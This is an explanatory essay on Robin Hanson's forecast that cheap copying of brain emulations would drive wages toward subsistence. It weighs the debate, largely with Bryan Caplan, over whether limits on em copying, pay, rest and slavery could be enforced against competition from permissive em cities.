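# Robin Hanson's argument that competition may defeat the regulation of brain emulations

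## What ems are and why copying would push their pay down

A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular person's brain, built from a scan and accurate enough to behave much as that person would. Nobody has made one. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since the 1990s that if ems become cheap they will take over most paid work, and that laws meant to soften the effects may not last. In his view, places that limit how people make, pay or treat ems would fall behind places that do not, unless the limits hold almost everywhere. Hanson presents this as a conditional forecast rather than a proof, and forecasting an outcome does not mean recommending it.

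The fullest statement is Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which came out in a revised and longer paperback in 2018. Hanson had already worked through the core of the economics in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he called ems "uploads".

In the book, Hanson asks what will probably happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, he contrasted this approach with projecting current trends and with guessing when a technology will arrive. He supposes that the technology has arrived and uses standard theory to work out what else changes. He starts from a world where supply and demand operate with little legal restraint. While he was writing the book, he told io9 in the interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that he chose this low-regulation baseline partly because it is easier to analyse, and that he expected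 many jurisdictions to regulate many things eventually. The conclusion below that pay would be low therefore applies to a world with no pay floor and no cap on copying.

All the copies descended from one original human make up a "clan". A "spur" is a copy that an em splits off for a short task, after which the spur ends or retires to a slower speed. Because an em is software, it thinks faster on faster hardware, and the hardware cost rises in proportion to its speed. Hanson expects this to hold from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. An hour of thought, as the em experiences it, therefore costs about the same at any speed in that range. Retirement can be very cheap, because an em slowed to a thousandth of its working speed costs a thousandth as much to keep.

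### From cheap copies to low wages

In the io9 interview Hanson gave the wage for a type of job as a sum. Once factories can turn out em computers quickly, pay must fall to the cost of running the em, plus the cost of training one em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work:

*wage = running cost + (training cost ÷ number of copies) + inducement to compete*

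Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that running one em for a working year costs 1,000 dollars in hardware, energy, cooling and space. This is its subsistence wage, the pay that just keeps it running. Training an em as a contract lawyer costs 1 million dollars, each copy works for one year, and an extra 50 dollars is enough to bring a rival into the trade. Human lawyers initially earn 100,000 dollars.

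At that wage, running one more copy of a trained em lawyer costs about 1,000 dollars and brings in 100,000, so people run more copies. Each new copy has to find a client, most obviously by charging a little less than the others. Another copy is still very profitable at 20,000 dollars, and still profitable at 5,000. With 1,000 copies sharing the training bill, the formula gives a wage of 1,000 + 1,000 + 50, or 2,050 dollars. With 100,000 copies, training adds only 10 dollars each and the wage is 1,060. A human lawyer who needs 15,000 dollars a year to live would have left the market long before the wage fell that low.

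In a niche trade with work for only 20 copies, however, each copy must earn back 50,000 dollars in training costs. That money goes to whoever paid for the training, not to the em.

This depends on two conditions. First, computers have to be plentiful. If they are scarce, ems bid up the rent on machines and wages rise with it, but the increase goes to the owners of the hardware. Second, copies of the same lawyer have to avoid a price war. Once the training is paid for, any one copy could work for 1,050 dollars, but if they all did, nobody would recover the million spent on training. In 1994 Hanson compared this to software, which sells for well above the cost of one more copy, and suggested that some copy families would centralise decisions about how many copies to make. A copy may not keep to such an agreement when the alternative is not to exist, but a breakdown would push pay down further.

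The same pressure applies to leisure. An em that works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for all twenty-four. A spur, a short-lived copy that works eight hours and then ends, costs a third as much per hour worked. Hanson told io9 that this saving is large enough to make most em workers spurs. In his book, he estimates the saving at a factor of two or three, but notes that the em that made the spur doesn't gain its experience of the task.

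This argument is called "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink towards subsistence when population can grow faster than output. People in rich countries have escaped that for a couple of centuries. In Hanson's 1994 account, the escape depends on how slowly people reproduce, because a child takes years to raise and train, and a fast-growing economy can grow faster than the population. A copied em starts work at once, fully trained, so the em population can grow as fast as factories build computers and lenders finance them. Hanson thinks the em economy might double every month or so. Bryan Caplan, a fellow George Mason economist and one of the book's sharper critics, accepts this part of the argument. Writing for Econlib on the day the book came out, he called the Malthusian model a "colossal failure" for biological humans but said it "finally comes into its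 own" once people can copy minds like software.

Low pay in this sense need not mean physical misery. Hanson's ems mostly live in comfortable virtual surroundings, without hunger or disease, because good scenery costs little compared with running a brain. Pay also becomes more equal, because copying ends the scarcity that lets talented workers earn more today. Caplan's Econlib post quotes Hanson's point that if lawyers stop costing more than janitors, employers will hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

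### Why a few willing people are enough

Hanson concedes that most people would refuse to be copied thousands of times to work for pay that only covers their running costs. His answer to this objection is the most important step in the wage argument.

*If Uploads Come First* uses the example of a contract lawyer who has become an upload and does not care whether more entities like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own computer and body and repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage has dropped to her minimum.

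Other lawyers may find the idea repellent, but their refusal does not keep wages up, because a handful of originals who accept the reasoning can supply the entire trade. Pay falls to roughly the lowest wage that any capable lawyer among them will take. Hanson concludes that, oddly, many of the previous contract lawyers lose their jobs while the number of contract lawyers goes up, and that a large fraction of those now working are copies of one person. Wages are only a little safer in trades where no upload has experience. If the wage there exceeds some upload's minimum plus the cost of learning the work, a lender has reason to finance copies who will learn it.

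If 99 out of 100 qualified people turn down a badly paid job today, the employer gets only one worker. An employer who could copy that worker would have as many workers as there were computers to run them.

Lending then speeds up the selection. Investors want borrowers who will repay, and Hanson expected them to look for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", those who would work for very little and still value being alive. These people get the loans and so make most of the copies. Each copy inherits the original's attitudes far more reliably than a child inherits a parent's. After enough rounds of copying, the typical worker accepts terms that the typical human would have refused.

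Productivity matters as much as willingness. The Overcoming Bias post *“Evicting” brain emulations* describes investors paying to train one em as a template and then running copies of it, since training each copy separately would be very wasteful. When a more productive template comes along, its copies outbid the old ones for hardware and replace them. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans.

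Hanson expects selection to favor the lineages that earn the best long-term return on what they spend, not the poorest possible ems. In the 1994 essay, uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves lose ground, but in the long run so do those who copy themselves recklessly, because they run down their wealth. Successful lineages can still spend on rest if it makes them work better, but consumption that does not pay for itself disappears.

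The argument depends on two assumptions that Hanson states in the book: enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. He defends both in a section of the first edition called "Enough Ems". The first looks safer because it requires so few willing people. The second is less obvious. If three or four clans make up most of a trade, and each already bargains as a unit, then only those clans need to agree to keep wages up, which is much easier than getting 100,000 separate lawyers to agree. In a note to his 1994 essay, Hanson defines "a few" uploads as enough that they cannot effectively conspire. So the forecast depends on the number of rival clans in each trade, or on how easily a new one can enter, and we can infer little about either from the size of the em population.

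### How far above subsistence

Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that once about 1,000 humans have become competing ems, and developers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to em minds, almost all wages should be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities. Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, asked in a review of the book whether "somewhat close" to subsistence meant 50% above it or 1%. He read the book as hinting at the larger figure and worried that short summaries would blur the difference. A commenter, presumably Hanson since he wrote "I should have been clearer about how far above subsistence", guessed that 10% is typical, with variation between individuals.

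Hanson estimated one source of that margin in a blog post, *Boost For Being Best*, while revising the book for the paperback. Even under the harshest competition, the best clan at a task can charge for its lead over the second best. Hanson treats ability as a draw from a normal distribution, takes the highest of 10 billion draws, and converts the result to productivity using the spread of present-day wages. By this estimate, the best person in the world at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3% more so than the runner-up. For an em working a 70-hour week, 3% is worth about 20 minutes of extra leisure a day.

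Hanson thinks this is too low, partly because real distributions have fatter tails and partly because the top clans would probably coordinate to some extent. If the best two cooperated fully against the third, they could take 30 and 10 extra minutes. These amounts are still small, and they depend on a guess about how talent is distributed at its extreme. In the invented example above, a 10% margin over running costs is 100 dollars a year. A legal minimum at that level would change little, but one at the 15,000 dollars that a human needs would be about fourteen times the market wage and would give employers a strong motive to evade it.

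### The guess that ems come first

All of this assumes that employers want em labour, and therefore that no other kind of AI does the same work more cheaply. Hanson expects ems to arrive first because emulating a brain resembles moving a program to a new machine. Engineers can do it without understanding how the program works, so long as they can model the small parts accurately. Writing a mind from scratch looked much harder to him. He told io9 that when he asked veteran AI researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years, they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. The book therefore assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems appear.

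In the first edition, as quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, Hanson expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30% of futures if its key assumptions hold, and to at least 10% overall. He later raised the overall figure to 80% because he thought AI would probably improve gradually across many separate tasks, leaving ems plenty to do whenever they arrived.

That confidence is hard to share now, because general-purpose AI systems have arrived while human brain emulation remains hypothetical. The survey of AI veterans now looks like a poor guide to the pace of progress. In the LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder judges emulation unlikely to compete with current AI systems on cost. Hanson's own timetable seems to have shortened. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compared ems with large language models and discussed full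 human-level AI within 60 to 90 years. He was still presenting the em scenario in *The Age of EM*, a talk at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico (Hanson 2026).

If other AI takes the jobs first, the wage formula still gives the lowest pay at which an em could afford to work, but employers may have no reason to offer even that.

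## Whether limits on copying, pay and treatment could be enforced

Hanson accepts that a minimum wage could keep em pay above the level competition would set, but he doubts that businesses would comply. He told io9 that the further a legal minimum rises above the natural wage, the more eager business people would be to evade it by using hidden copies of themselves, and that stopping them might take draconian enforcement.

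A higher minimum wage requires larger fines to deter employers from hiding copies. The invented lawyers cost 1,000 dollars a year to run and earn 1,060, so with a minimum wage of 1,200 dollars, an employer saves 140 dollars a year on each hidden copy. If inspectors find one hidden copy in a hundred each year, the fine must exceed 14,000 dollars to make hiding unprofitable. With a minimum wage of 15,000 dollars, the saving is 13,940 dollars and the fine must be about 1.4 million. Few firms could pay that for more than a handful of copies, so the government would need harsher penalties than fines, or far better detection.

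Underpaid workers help enforce a minimum wage today because they can complain. A hidden copy has less reason to complain, since it shares the original's outlook, accepted the pay, and would not exist without the offence. If it is a spur, it will also be gone by the end of the day. A legislature could offer legal status and back pay to any copy that reports itself, so that the difference between the legal wage and its actual pay would give it a reason to come forward, just as it gives the employer a reason to break the law. That might work on copies of a hired em, but it seems less likely to work in the case Hanson describes, where the owner and the hidden workers are copies of one person and, by his account, trust each other more than relatives do.

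Legislators would also have to decide whether a minimum wage covers calendar time or time as the em experiences it. A minimum of 15,000 dollars per calendar year would not help an em that runs fifteen times faster than a human, because it already earns 15,900 dollars a year for what it experiences as fifteen years of work. Nearly all of that money goes on hardware. Hanson's best guess, given on The Jim Rutt Show, is that the typical em runs about 1,000 times faster than a human. To have any effect, the minimum would have to apply to each hour the em experiences, so inspectors would need to know how fast every em had been running.

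A creation limit, meaning a rule on who, if anyone, may make or copy ems and how often, raises the same counting problem. In a 1994 essay, Hanson wrote that covert uploading and copying might continue even under a world government, perhaps hidden by cryptography, though he did not explain how. Encryption can conceal what a computer is running, but the computer still draws electricity and gives off heat, so an inspector could compare a building's power use with the ems registered there. This would expose a secret em factory more easily than a few extra copies in a busy data centre. In the same essay, Hanson imagined billions of tiny uploads in a single high-rise. An audit of that building accurate to 1% could miss tens of millions of them.

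In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that enforcing limits on copying would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. But the book also describes tools that would help. A police spur, a copy of an em made for a short task, could search private files, report only the offences it found, and then end, so that nothing else leaked out. Ems would also want reliable records of who copied whom. If searches intruded so little on privacy, one of the main objections to frequent inspection would weaken. But a government might not use such searches against its most productive firms.

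In his 1994 essay, Hanson argues that if voters demand action, politicians should tax uploads and copies rather than ban them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. If the tax were 50 dollars a copy, someone who hid a copy would save only 50 dollars. He also notes that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich.

### What rest and retirement would cost

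Welfare rules, which govern how people treat existing ems, differ enormously in cost. A rule that every em must rest for sixteen hours after working eight would be expensive, because it would undo the saving that spurs offer and triple the hardware needed per hour worked. Requiring short breaks would add little cost. The book, as Scott Alexander quotes it in *Book review*, estimates that fatigue lowers mental performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores it at 1% a minute. Employers would therefore give up roughly a tenth of the working day to breaks even without a law.

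Employers could also obey the letter of a rest rule cheaply. Alexander describes an em surgeon who sleeps for one full night. The employer saves that rested state and starts a fresh copy from it whenever the working copy tires. Every copy remembers the night's sleep, but the employer pays for the hardware to run it only once. If the rule is written in clock hours, the employer can instead slow the em to a thousandth of its normal speed for the sixteen hours off. The em then experiences 58 seconds of rest, and the hardware costs almost nothing. To close both loopholes, legislators would have to adopt the version of the rule that triples the cost, which requires rest for each separate copy, measured in hours as the em experiences them.

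Retirement at a slower speed can be far cheaper. To illustrate, suppose that savings double every month, as Hanson expects the economy to do, and that hardware prices stay constant. A month has about 730 hours, so savings grow by about 0.095% an hour. Let *c* be the cost of running an em at human speed for an hour. An em that does an eight-hour task at human speed and then retires to a thousandth of that speed costs *c*/1,000 an hour to keep. The sum that would pay for this forever is:

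*(c ÷ 1,000) ÷ 0.00095 = about 1.05c*

The task itself cost 8*c*, so endless retirement adds about 13%.

For an em that works a thousand times faster than a human, the eight hours pass in 29 seconds of clock time. The task still costs 8*c*, but the retirement lasts just as long on the calendar. If the em slows to a thousandth of its working speed, it runs at human speed, where endless retirement costs about 130 times as much as the task. To bring that back to 13% of the task's cost, the em has to retire at a thousandth of human speed, or a millionth of its working speed.

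These figures depend heavily on how fast savings grow. If savings doubled every year instead of every month, retirement for the em that worked at human speed would cost about 1.6 times as much as its task. If they doubled every 15 years, Hanson's figure for today's economy, it would cost about 24 times as much. *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, a blog post from the forecasting project AI Impacts, explains that a slow em needs about as much memory as a fast one. Once memory is the main expense, slowing the em further therefore saves little.

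The money spent on an em's retirement may not buy it much experience. At a thousandth of human speed, a retired em experiences about nine hours in a calendar year. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, and he told io9 that wars and revolutions could cut retirement short. A law could therefore promise the em only about 9 to 18 hours of experience, and anything more would depend on what follows the em era.

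A ban on deletion could cost less still if employers could comply by storing an em without running it. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save archive copies of themselves at least once every five minutes of subjective time. He doubts ems would ask for more, because they would see the end of a spur as something they chose not to remember. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason magazine, quotes his view that deleting a copy made a few hours ago is usually a rather small loss, and responds, "Really?" If Hanson is right about how ems would feel, pressure to enforce the ban would have to come mostly from outsiders.

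### Whether slavery would pay

An owner's income from a slave is what the slave produces minus the cost of upkeep and management, according to Econlib's account of research on the American South. Hanson told io9 that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence, and that higher wages attracted slavers. All but 50 dollars of the em lawyer's pay covers running costs and training, so an owner who pays no wage saves only that 50, minus the cost of any guards or monitoring. Earlier, while human lawyers still earn 100,000 dollars, the same em earns its owner about 99,000 a year above its running cost.

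So the argument works better once wages have fallen than at the start. For the early period, Hanson makes a different argument in *The Future of Slavery*. Because the first scans would destroy the brain, he expects the first ems to be well-paid volunteers from a world that forbids slavery. They would not volunteer if they expected to become slaves. He admits that attitudes could change later.

Slavery could occur even if its profits were thin, because competition favours the cheapest way to produce. If coercion lowered the lawyer's output by 5%, the owner would lose more than the 50 dollars saved. If it raised output by 5%, coerced ems would undercut free ones. How fear and docility affect work therefore matters more than the size of the wage.

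In his first review of the book, Caplan (2016) asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life, and motivate them with threats of pain or sudden death. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had not ruled out slavery, but had said there was no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves. He argued that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work, and that fear of pain does not drive the highly productive people whom most ems would resemble.

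Caplan replied that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit. If they cannot quit, Caplan (2016) argued, terror works even for complex tasks, citing the Soviet scientists who quickly built a nuclear bomb under threat of death. He agreed that Soviet and Nazi camps had low productivity, but said their main aim was to crush enemies. The bomb project is only one case, and patriotism or scientific ambition may also have motivated the scientists.

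Hanson's review of the history of slavery is better evidence, because slaves could not quit either. He distinguishes full control, where the owner dictates each action and uses pain freely, from looser arrangements. Slaves under full control rowed galleys, dug in mines and picked cotton. Domestic slaves, and slaves in jobs that needed judgement or creativity, more often kept some control over their work and some of what they earned. Others only owed a debt or a share of their income. Most em jobs would be complex, so Hanson expects full control to be inefficient for them, and thinks debt would work as well as slavery.

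Caplan (2016) attributed the looser arrangements to owners not knowing how much each slave could produce. An owner who threatened to kill everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of the slaves. With ems, he argued, the owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, and see what they achieve. Every later copy would then face horrible pain if it achieved less.

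The strength of this argument depends on how alike the tasks are. Hanson expects spurs to do most em work, often in tasks of about an hour, and an employer could easily set such a benchmark for a task that thousands of copies repeat. Setting one for a manager whose problems change from week to week would be much harder. Peter McCluskey raised a related difficulty in a comment on Caplan's post. If a human owner checks on the workers once a day, ordinary ems would go three or four years of their own time between inspections, about as long as sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, and top managers would go millennia. The owner would have to leave supervision to other ems, who might sympathise with the workers.

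### Errors in the history

In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Bradley Hansen (2016), an economic historian with no interest in the em question, corrected several claims in Hanson's review. Hanson had written that slaves were about 10% of the population of the American South. Hansen replied that they made up at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also written that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. Hansen replied that nobody knows the figure, and that as many as 10% of former slaves told African-American interviewers that their father was white. Hansen also said he knew of no historian who treats indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery, as Hanson seemed to.

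The population figures weaken Hanson's use of history. He can still say that most people in the past were not slaves, but slavery could clearly become the main form of labour in a region where it suited the main crop. Hansen's last correction, on credit, also weakens Hanson's argument. Hanson had suggested that Southern owners did not let slaves buy their freedom with debt either because credit markets failed or, more plausibly, because full control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen pointed to research showing well-developed credit markets for buying slaves. This makes the first reason less convincing, though it does not settle the question, because lending to a slave is different from lending to someone buying one. The second reason is close to Caplan's view, at least for work like picking cotton.

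Hanson concedes that full control would probably be efficient for some em jobs, and points out that where slavery is legal, copies of a single enslaved em could fill all of them. Enforcers of a ban would therefore have to catch nearly every case, because someone who secretly owned one suitable em could copy it instead of capturing more. Detection would be difficult because, as Hanson noted in 1994, someone could torture an upload without leaving direct physical evidence.

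Enforcement has the most support when copies are stolen. In the 1994 essay, Hanson warns that an upload who loses one copy to pirates could end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves. The clan would have a personal reason to hunt for those copies, and a financial one, because they would compete with the original for work. Nobody would have a comparable reason to look for an em that its legal owner mistreats.

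### Docile workers and altered minds

Caplan doesn't think owners would need to torture ems much. In a later clarification, he argued that docile slaves are more profitable because owners spend nothing on frightening them into compliance, and that humans would choose obedient people to copy. He also expected most humans to have less sympathy for ems than for animals, and to treat them more like characters in a video game. This does not alarm him, because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

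Hanson found little support in personality research for Caplan's assumption that brain emulations (ems) would be docile and robot-like. Docility goes with agreeableness, which tends to help at work, but more strongly with neuroticism, which does not. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson asked for examples of highly productive workers who are robot-like in Caplan's sense. Much of Hanson's book, *The Age of Em*, depends on whether ems would be like this. Caplan checked claims from five random pages and judged the book 80% wrong. Using the same verdicts, Hanson counted 63% wrong, and only 31% without the assumption that ems are robot-like.

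Caplan argues that anyone who thinks ems can suffer should want welfare rules, but that most voters would not, and that any place that adopted them would lose out to competitors. Hanson argues that a ban on slavery or torture costs most employers little, because free workers do complex jobs at least as well as coerced ones. Competition would then put little pressure on the ban, except in routine work. Hanson has the better evidence on how people have done complex work, while Caplan is more convincing about short, repeated tasks that an employer can measure. Each could therefore be right about a different part of the em economy.

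Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, raised a possibility that fits neither view well. *Book review* suggests that employers would use the equivalent of stimulant drugs, aimed at particular parts of an em's brain, to keep workers' minds from wandering. They could reload any mind they damaged from a backup. Employers might even control the reward centre, the part of the brain that produces pleasure, and Alexander considers this worse than slavery. As with low pay, employers would need only the few people who accept such treatment.

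In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that this underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. Breaks raise productivity, wandering minds notice hidden problems and opportunities, and love and sex help people maintain relationships. His example was Alexander himself, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays and would probably not get more done on drugs that made him forget sex and focus on his immediate tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that the best worker is one who can think only about the current task, but it is less convincing for a spur whose whole life is a one-hour task. Hanson does not discuss an employer who controls the reward centre, and he gives no long-term assurances.

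If such changes do raise output, employers would be as tempted to break a ban on them as to break a high minimum wage law. The ban would also be harder to enforce, because the evidence would be inside the em's mind, and an em questioned by an inspector about its treatment might say only that it loved its work.

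## Why permissive em cities would outgrow cautious ones

A government that caught every hidden copy would still have rivals outside its borders. Hanson told io9 that if most places run by humans are slow and cautious about the first ems, he expects the em economy to take off in the few places that quickly adopt em-friendly practices. Those places, he said, "would soon dominate the world".

Permissive places can outgrow cautious ones without conquering them or persuading them to change their laws. Investors build em computers where the law allows it, the ems there earn money that pays for more computers, and everywhere else becomes a shrinking share of the total economy. Hanson told Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that even the first ems would come from a regime that lets people make them. Only an agreement among nearly all governments would keep investors from finding a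 place to build.

Hanson expects many jurisdictions to regulate eventually, but he thinks competition would favour rules that give a place an advantage. His examples are intellectual property rules that encourage innovation and a new kind of auction for city land.

### Why ems would crowd together

Congestion limits the size of cities today. Ems could mostly meet in virtual offices while the computers running them stay in place, so a city could grow much larger before traffic limited it. Hanson pictures a few tall, hot cities packed with computers, where cooling pipes take up about half the volume. *The Age of Em* suggests that most ems might live in a handful of these cities, or even in one.

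Caplan doubts this in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, pointing out that telecommuting has done little to enlarge cities so far and that virtual beings lose most of the social reasons to live near each other. But distance matters more to ems because they think so fast. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, which feels like a second to an em running 1,000 times faster than a human. When that em calls a colleague 100 kilometres away, the signal's round trip takes one second of the em's time, and at 10,000 kilometres it takes 100 seconds. A human on the longer call waits a tenth of a second and barely notices. Ems who need to talk to each other therefore have to keep their hardware close together.

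Central space would be expensive, and neighbours' heat and vibration would matter a great deal. Hanson suggests selling this space by combinatorial auction, where people can bid for packages of lots. Suppose a city is selling two adjoining blocks. One firm offers 100 for the pair because its machines need to share a cooling system. A second firm offers 60 for one block, and a third offers 30 for the other. The auctioneer chooses the combination of bids that raises the most money, so the first firm gets both blocks. In two separate sales, it might have won only one block, which it couldn't use.

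In *Em City By Combo Auction*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists what a bid for space could specify, including the volume and shape of the space, its surface temperature, power and cooling, its distance from particular residents, and how much vibration it may give off. Utility companies would also bid for space, and the proceeds would cover the utilities' fixed costs and repay the city's investors. Hanson despairs of today's comfortable cities adopting the system, but thinks places competing to host the first ems might.

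A permissive em city could have many rules, perhaps even a ban on torture, but probably not a minimum wage set at fourteen times the market wage.

### Where the one-month figure comes from

How far a cautious place falls behind depends on how fast the others grow. Hanson gives two reasons for assuming that the em economy doubles every month.

Caplan's review for Econlib quotes a passage from Hanson's *The Age of Em* about 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. Such a printer could copy itself in about a week if machines could make the other half equally fast, or in about five weeks if the other half took ten times as long. Hanson infers that present-day manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months. With ems, factories could also reproduce the workforce, since they can make the computers ems run on.

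The other reason is that growth has jumped before. By the book's figures, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging and every 1,000 years under farming, and industry then cut the doubling time of output to 15 years. *Economics Of The Singularity*, an earlier essay by Hanson in IEEE Spectrum, describes the jump from farming to industry as a speed-up of about 60 times. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to three months, and one as large as the 250-fold jump from foraging to farming would cut it to about three weeks. The book's own range from this method is a week to a month. Hanson calls the method a weak clue, and two past jumps cannot settle whether the doubling time would be weeks or months.

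### What caution costs when the economy doubles every month

If one of two otherwise identical em cities starts six months late, the first will already have doubled six times, leaving the late city 1/64 its size. If both then grow at the same rate, that ratio won't change. As the research organisation Forethought explains in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), economies that grow at equal exponential rates keep the same relative sizes.

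A rule that slows growth does more damage the longer it lasts. Suppose the cities start together, but one has a rule that stretches its doubling time from 1 month to 1.1. After two years the unrestricted city has doubled 24 times and the other 21.8 times:

*2^(24 − 21.8) = about 4.5*

After two years, the restricted city is 4.5 times smaller, and the gap is still widening. If today's economy, which doubles every 15 years, also took 10% longer to double, it would be less than 1% smaller after two years. A 4.5-fold gap would take 360 years.

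Even cheap welfare rules can leave a city far behind its rivals. A law requiring endless slow retirement for ems adds 13% to the cost of an eight-hour task at human speed. If it lengthened a city's doubling time by the same proportion, a rival without the law would be nearly seven times as large after two years.

A one-off loss does not compound. Suppose a city makes the builders of its first em centre give a fifth of their capital to the human workers they will displace. The centre starts 20% smaller than its rival and stays 20% smaller, as if it had opened ten days late. A government that wants to compensate its citizens would so lose less by charging once at the start than by taxing every copy, as Hanson proposed in 1994. But investors may go elsewhere to avoid the charge, and if the city takes six months to find others, the delay will set it back far more than the charge itself.

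All this is very fast for a human legislature, which might spend six months on hearings. To an em running at 1,000 times human speed, a month feels like 83 years. Ems who governed a city would have time to notice that it was falling behind and repeal the rule, so caution is most dangerous for places where humans still make the laws.

A city that starts late may also be able to catch up. Forethought's main doubt about one country outgrowing the rest is that laggards can copy technology the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The leader's companies would also want to sell to the laggards. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying happen at an ordinary human pace, so they may not keep up with an economy advancing 100 times faster than normal. This problem would be worse for a human-run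 city than for an em-run one.

A cautious city that never catches up may still survive. In a 2016 Econlib post about a debate that year, Caplan complains that Hanson used "dominate" in a weak sense, under which tractors already dominate farming. That weak sense is enough for the argument about regulation, because a cautious city might protect every em within its borders for as long as it lasts, while nearly all ems live somewhere else.

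### Bottlenecks and zoning

Caplan calls monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". On Econlib he predicts hundreds of bottlenecks, including natural resources, suitable locations and any crucial task that ems do badly and slow humans have to finish. Zoning alone might be enough to prevent such rapid growth. He expects Hanson to answer that the em economy will start wherever the rules are friendliest, but says that even the friendliest places have plenty of regulatory hurdles, especially for technologies that threaten those in power. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

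Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He expects regulation to delay the em economy too, and says his book is mainly about what happens afterwards. He questioned whether the obstacles would last when overcoming them might quickly let a city or nation dominate the world. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, he added that Caplan seems to accept that standard growth models can predict much faster growth once factories make substitutes for workers.

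In his reply to Hanson, Caplan argued that an economy has to overcome an "accelerating series of bottlenecks" to keep doubling every month. Even if ems arrive, he thinks one-in-a-million odds of monthly doubling are generous.

Hanson's answer works well against zoning, because only one city has to waive its rules and the reward for doing so is enormous. It works less well against physical delays, because even if the prospect of ruling the world persuades a council to approve a power station, building it still takes time.

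Recent work on robots gives a better idea of these delays, since robots, like ems, are workers that factories can make. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. With the production methods of 2017, its physical output would double about once a year. The more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts Hanson's own 2001 model among the estimates that broadly agree. Its third part estimates that if firms redesigned production around cheap labour, the doubling time would fall to between four and eight months, but existing methods could not push it much lower. *The industrial explosion* separately suggests that robots would at first take about a year to double in number.

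These estimates count against both Caplan's forecast and Hanson's. Mining is only about 1% of output, so costlier minerals would barely slow growth. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it required more human workers. That would leave more than four years to automate the remaining tasks if production doubled every year, but only a little over four months at Hanson's pace. The shorter time gives some support to Caplan's point about accelerating bottlenecks.

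Construction time causes similar trouble. *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with a simple economy that reinvests everything it makes. Let *a* be the new equipment that each dollar of working equipment produces in a month, and *L* the number of months before new equipment starts work. The monthly growth rate *g* then satisfies:

*g = a × e^(−gL)*

Monthly doubling means *g* is 0.69. With no delay, each dollar of equipment must produce 69 cents' worth of new equipment a month. With a three-month delay, the economy must double three times in that time, so each dollar must produce eight times as much, or about 5.50 dollars a month. For comparison, the series estimates that American industry with robot workers, running around the clock as in wartime, could grow by about 7 cents per dollar a month before allowing for construction delays.

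Ems would presumably arrive with better machines than those of 2017. A commenter on the series calculated a doubling time of about five weeks, mostly by making everything five times smaller, because small machines work faster. One month is therefore conceivable, but it depends on manufacturing technology that nobody has built, and the evidence from existing industry points to something nearer a year. The difference matters a great deal for regulation:

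| Doubling time | Lead over a city that starts six months late | Lead after two years over a city whose doubling time is 10% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (Hanson's assumption) | 64 times | 4.5 times |
| 6 months (redesigned production) | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year (Binder) | 1.4 times | 1.13 times |
| 7.5 years (would amaze Caplan) | 1.05 times | 1.02 times |
| 15 years (today) | 1.02 times | 1.01 times |

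Binder argues, much as Hanson does, that if one American state keeps the robots out, the next one will build them and collect the profits. If production doubles every year, a permissive place with a two-year head start will produce four times as much as a cautious one. With slower growth, a government that was 12% behind after two years could still change its mind, and would have time to negotiate with its neighbours.

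The book suggests that nations and cities would merge if most ems lived in a few huge cities. Caplan disputes this too, and thinks free-trade zones are more likely, especially if the em era lasts only a couple of years. A cautious country could then host ems under separate rules and keep its own laws elsewhere. If the zone started with 1% of the country's output and doubled every month while the rest stood still, its output would exceed the rest of the country's in under seven months, or in under seven years if it doubled annually. The country might avoid a merger but still lose any practical ability to control the zone.

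### Whether human owners could set terms

Caplan expects humans to stay in charge because they will own everything. Bet On It compares them to chief executives, who cannot follow every detail of their firms but have the final say. If he is right, owners could insist on decent treatment for ems wherever the hardware was.

In a comment on Caplan's Econlib review, Hanson asked how much control stockholders really have over public companies today. Human owners of em firms would have less, because a typical em would experience a thousand years between annual shareholders' meetings. Waiting for instructions would also slow growth. If a firm stopped work one day in thirty for its owners to make decisions, a rival that kept working would be about 1.7 times as large after two years.

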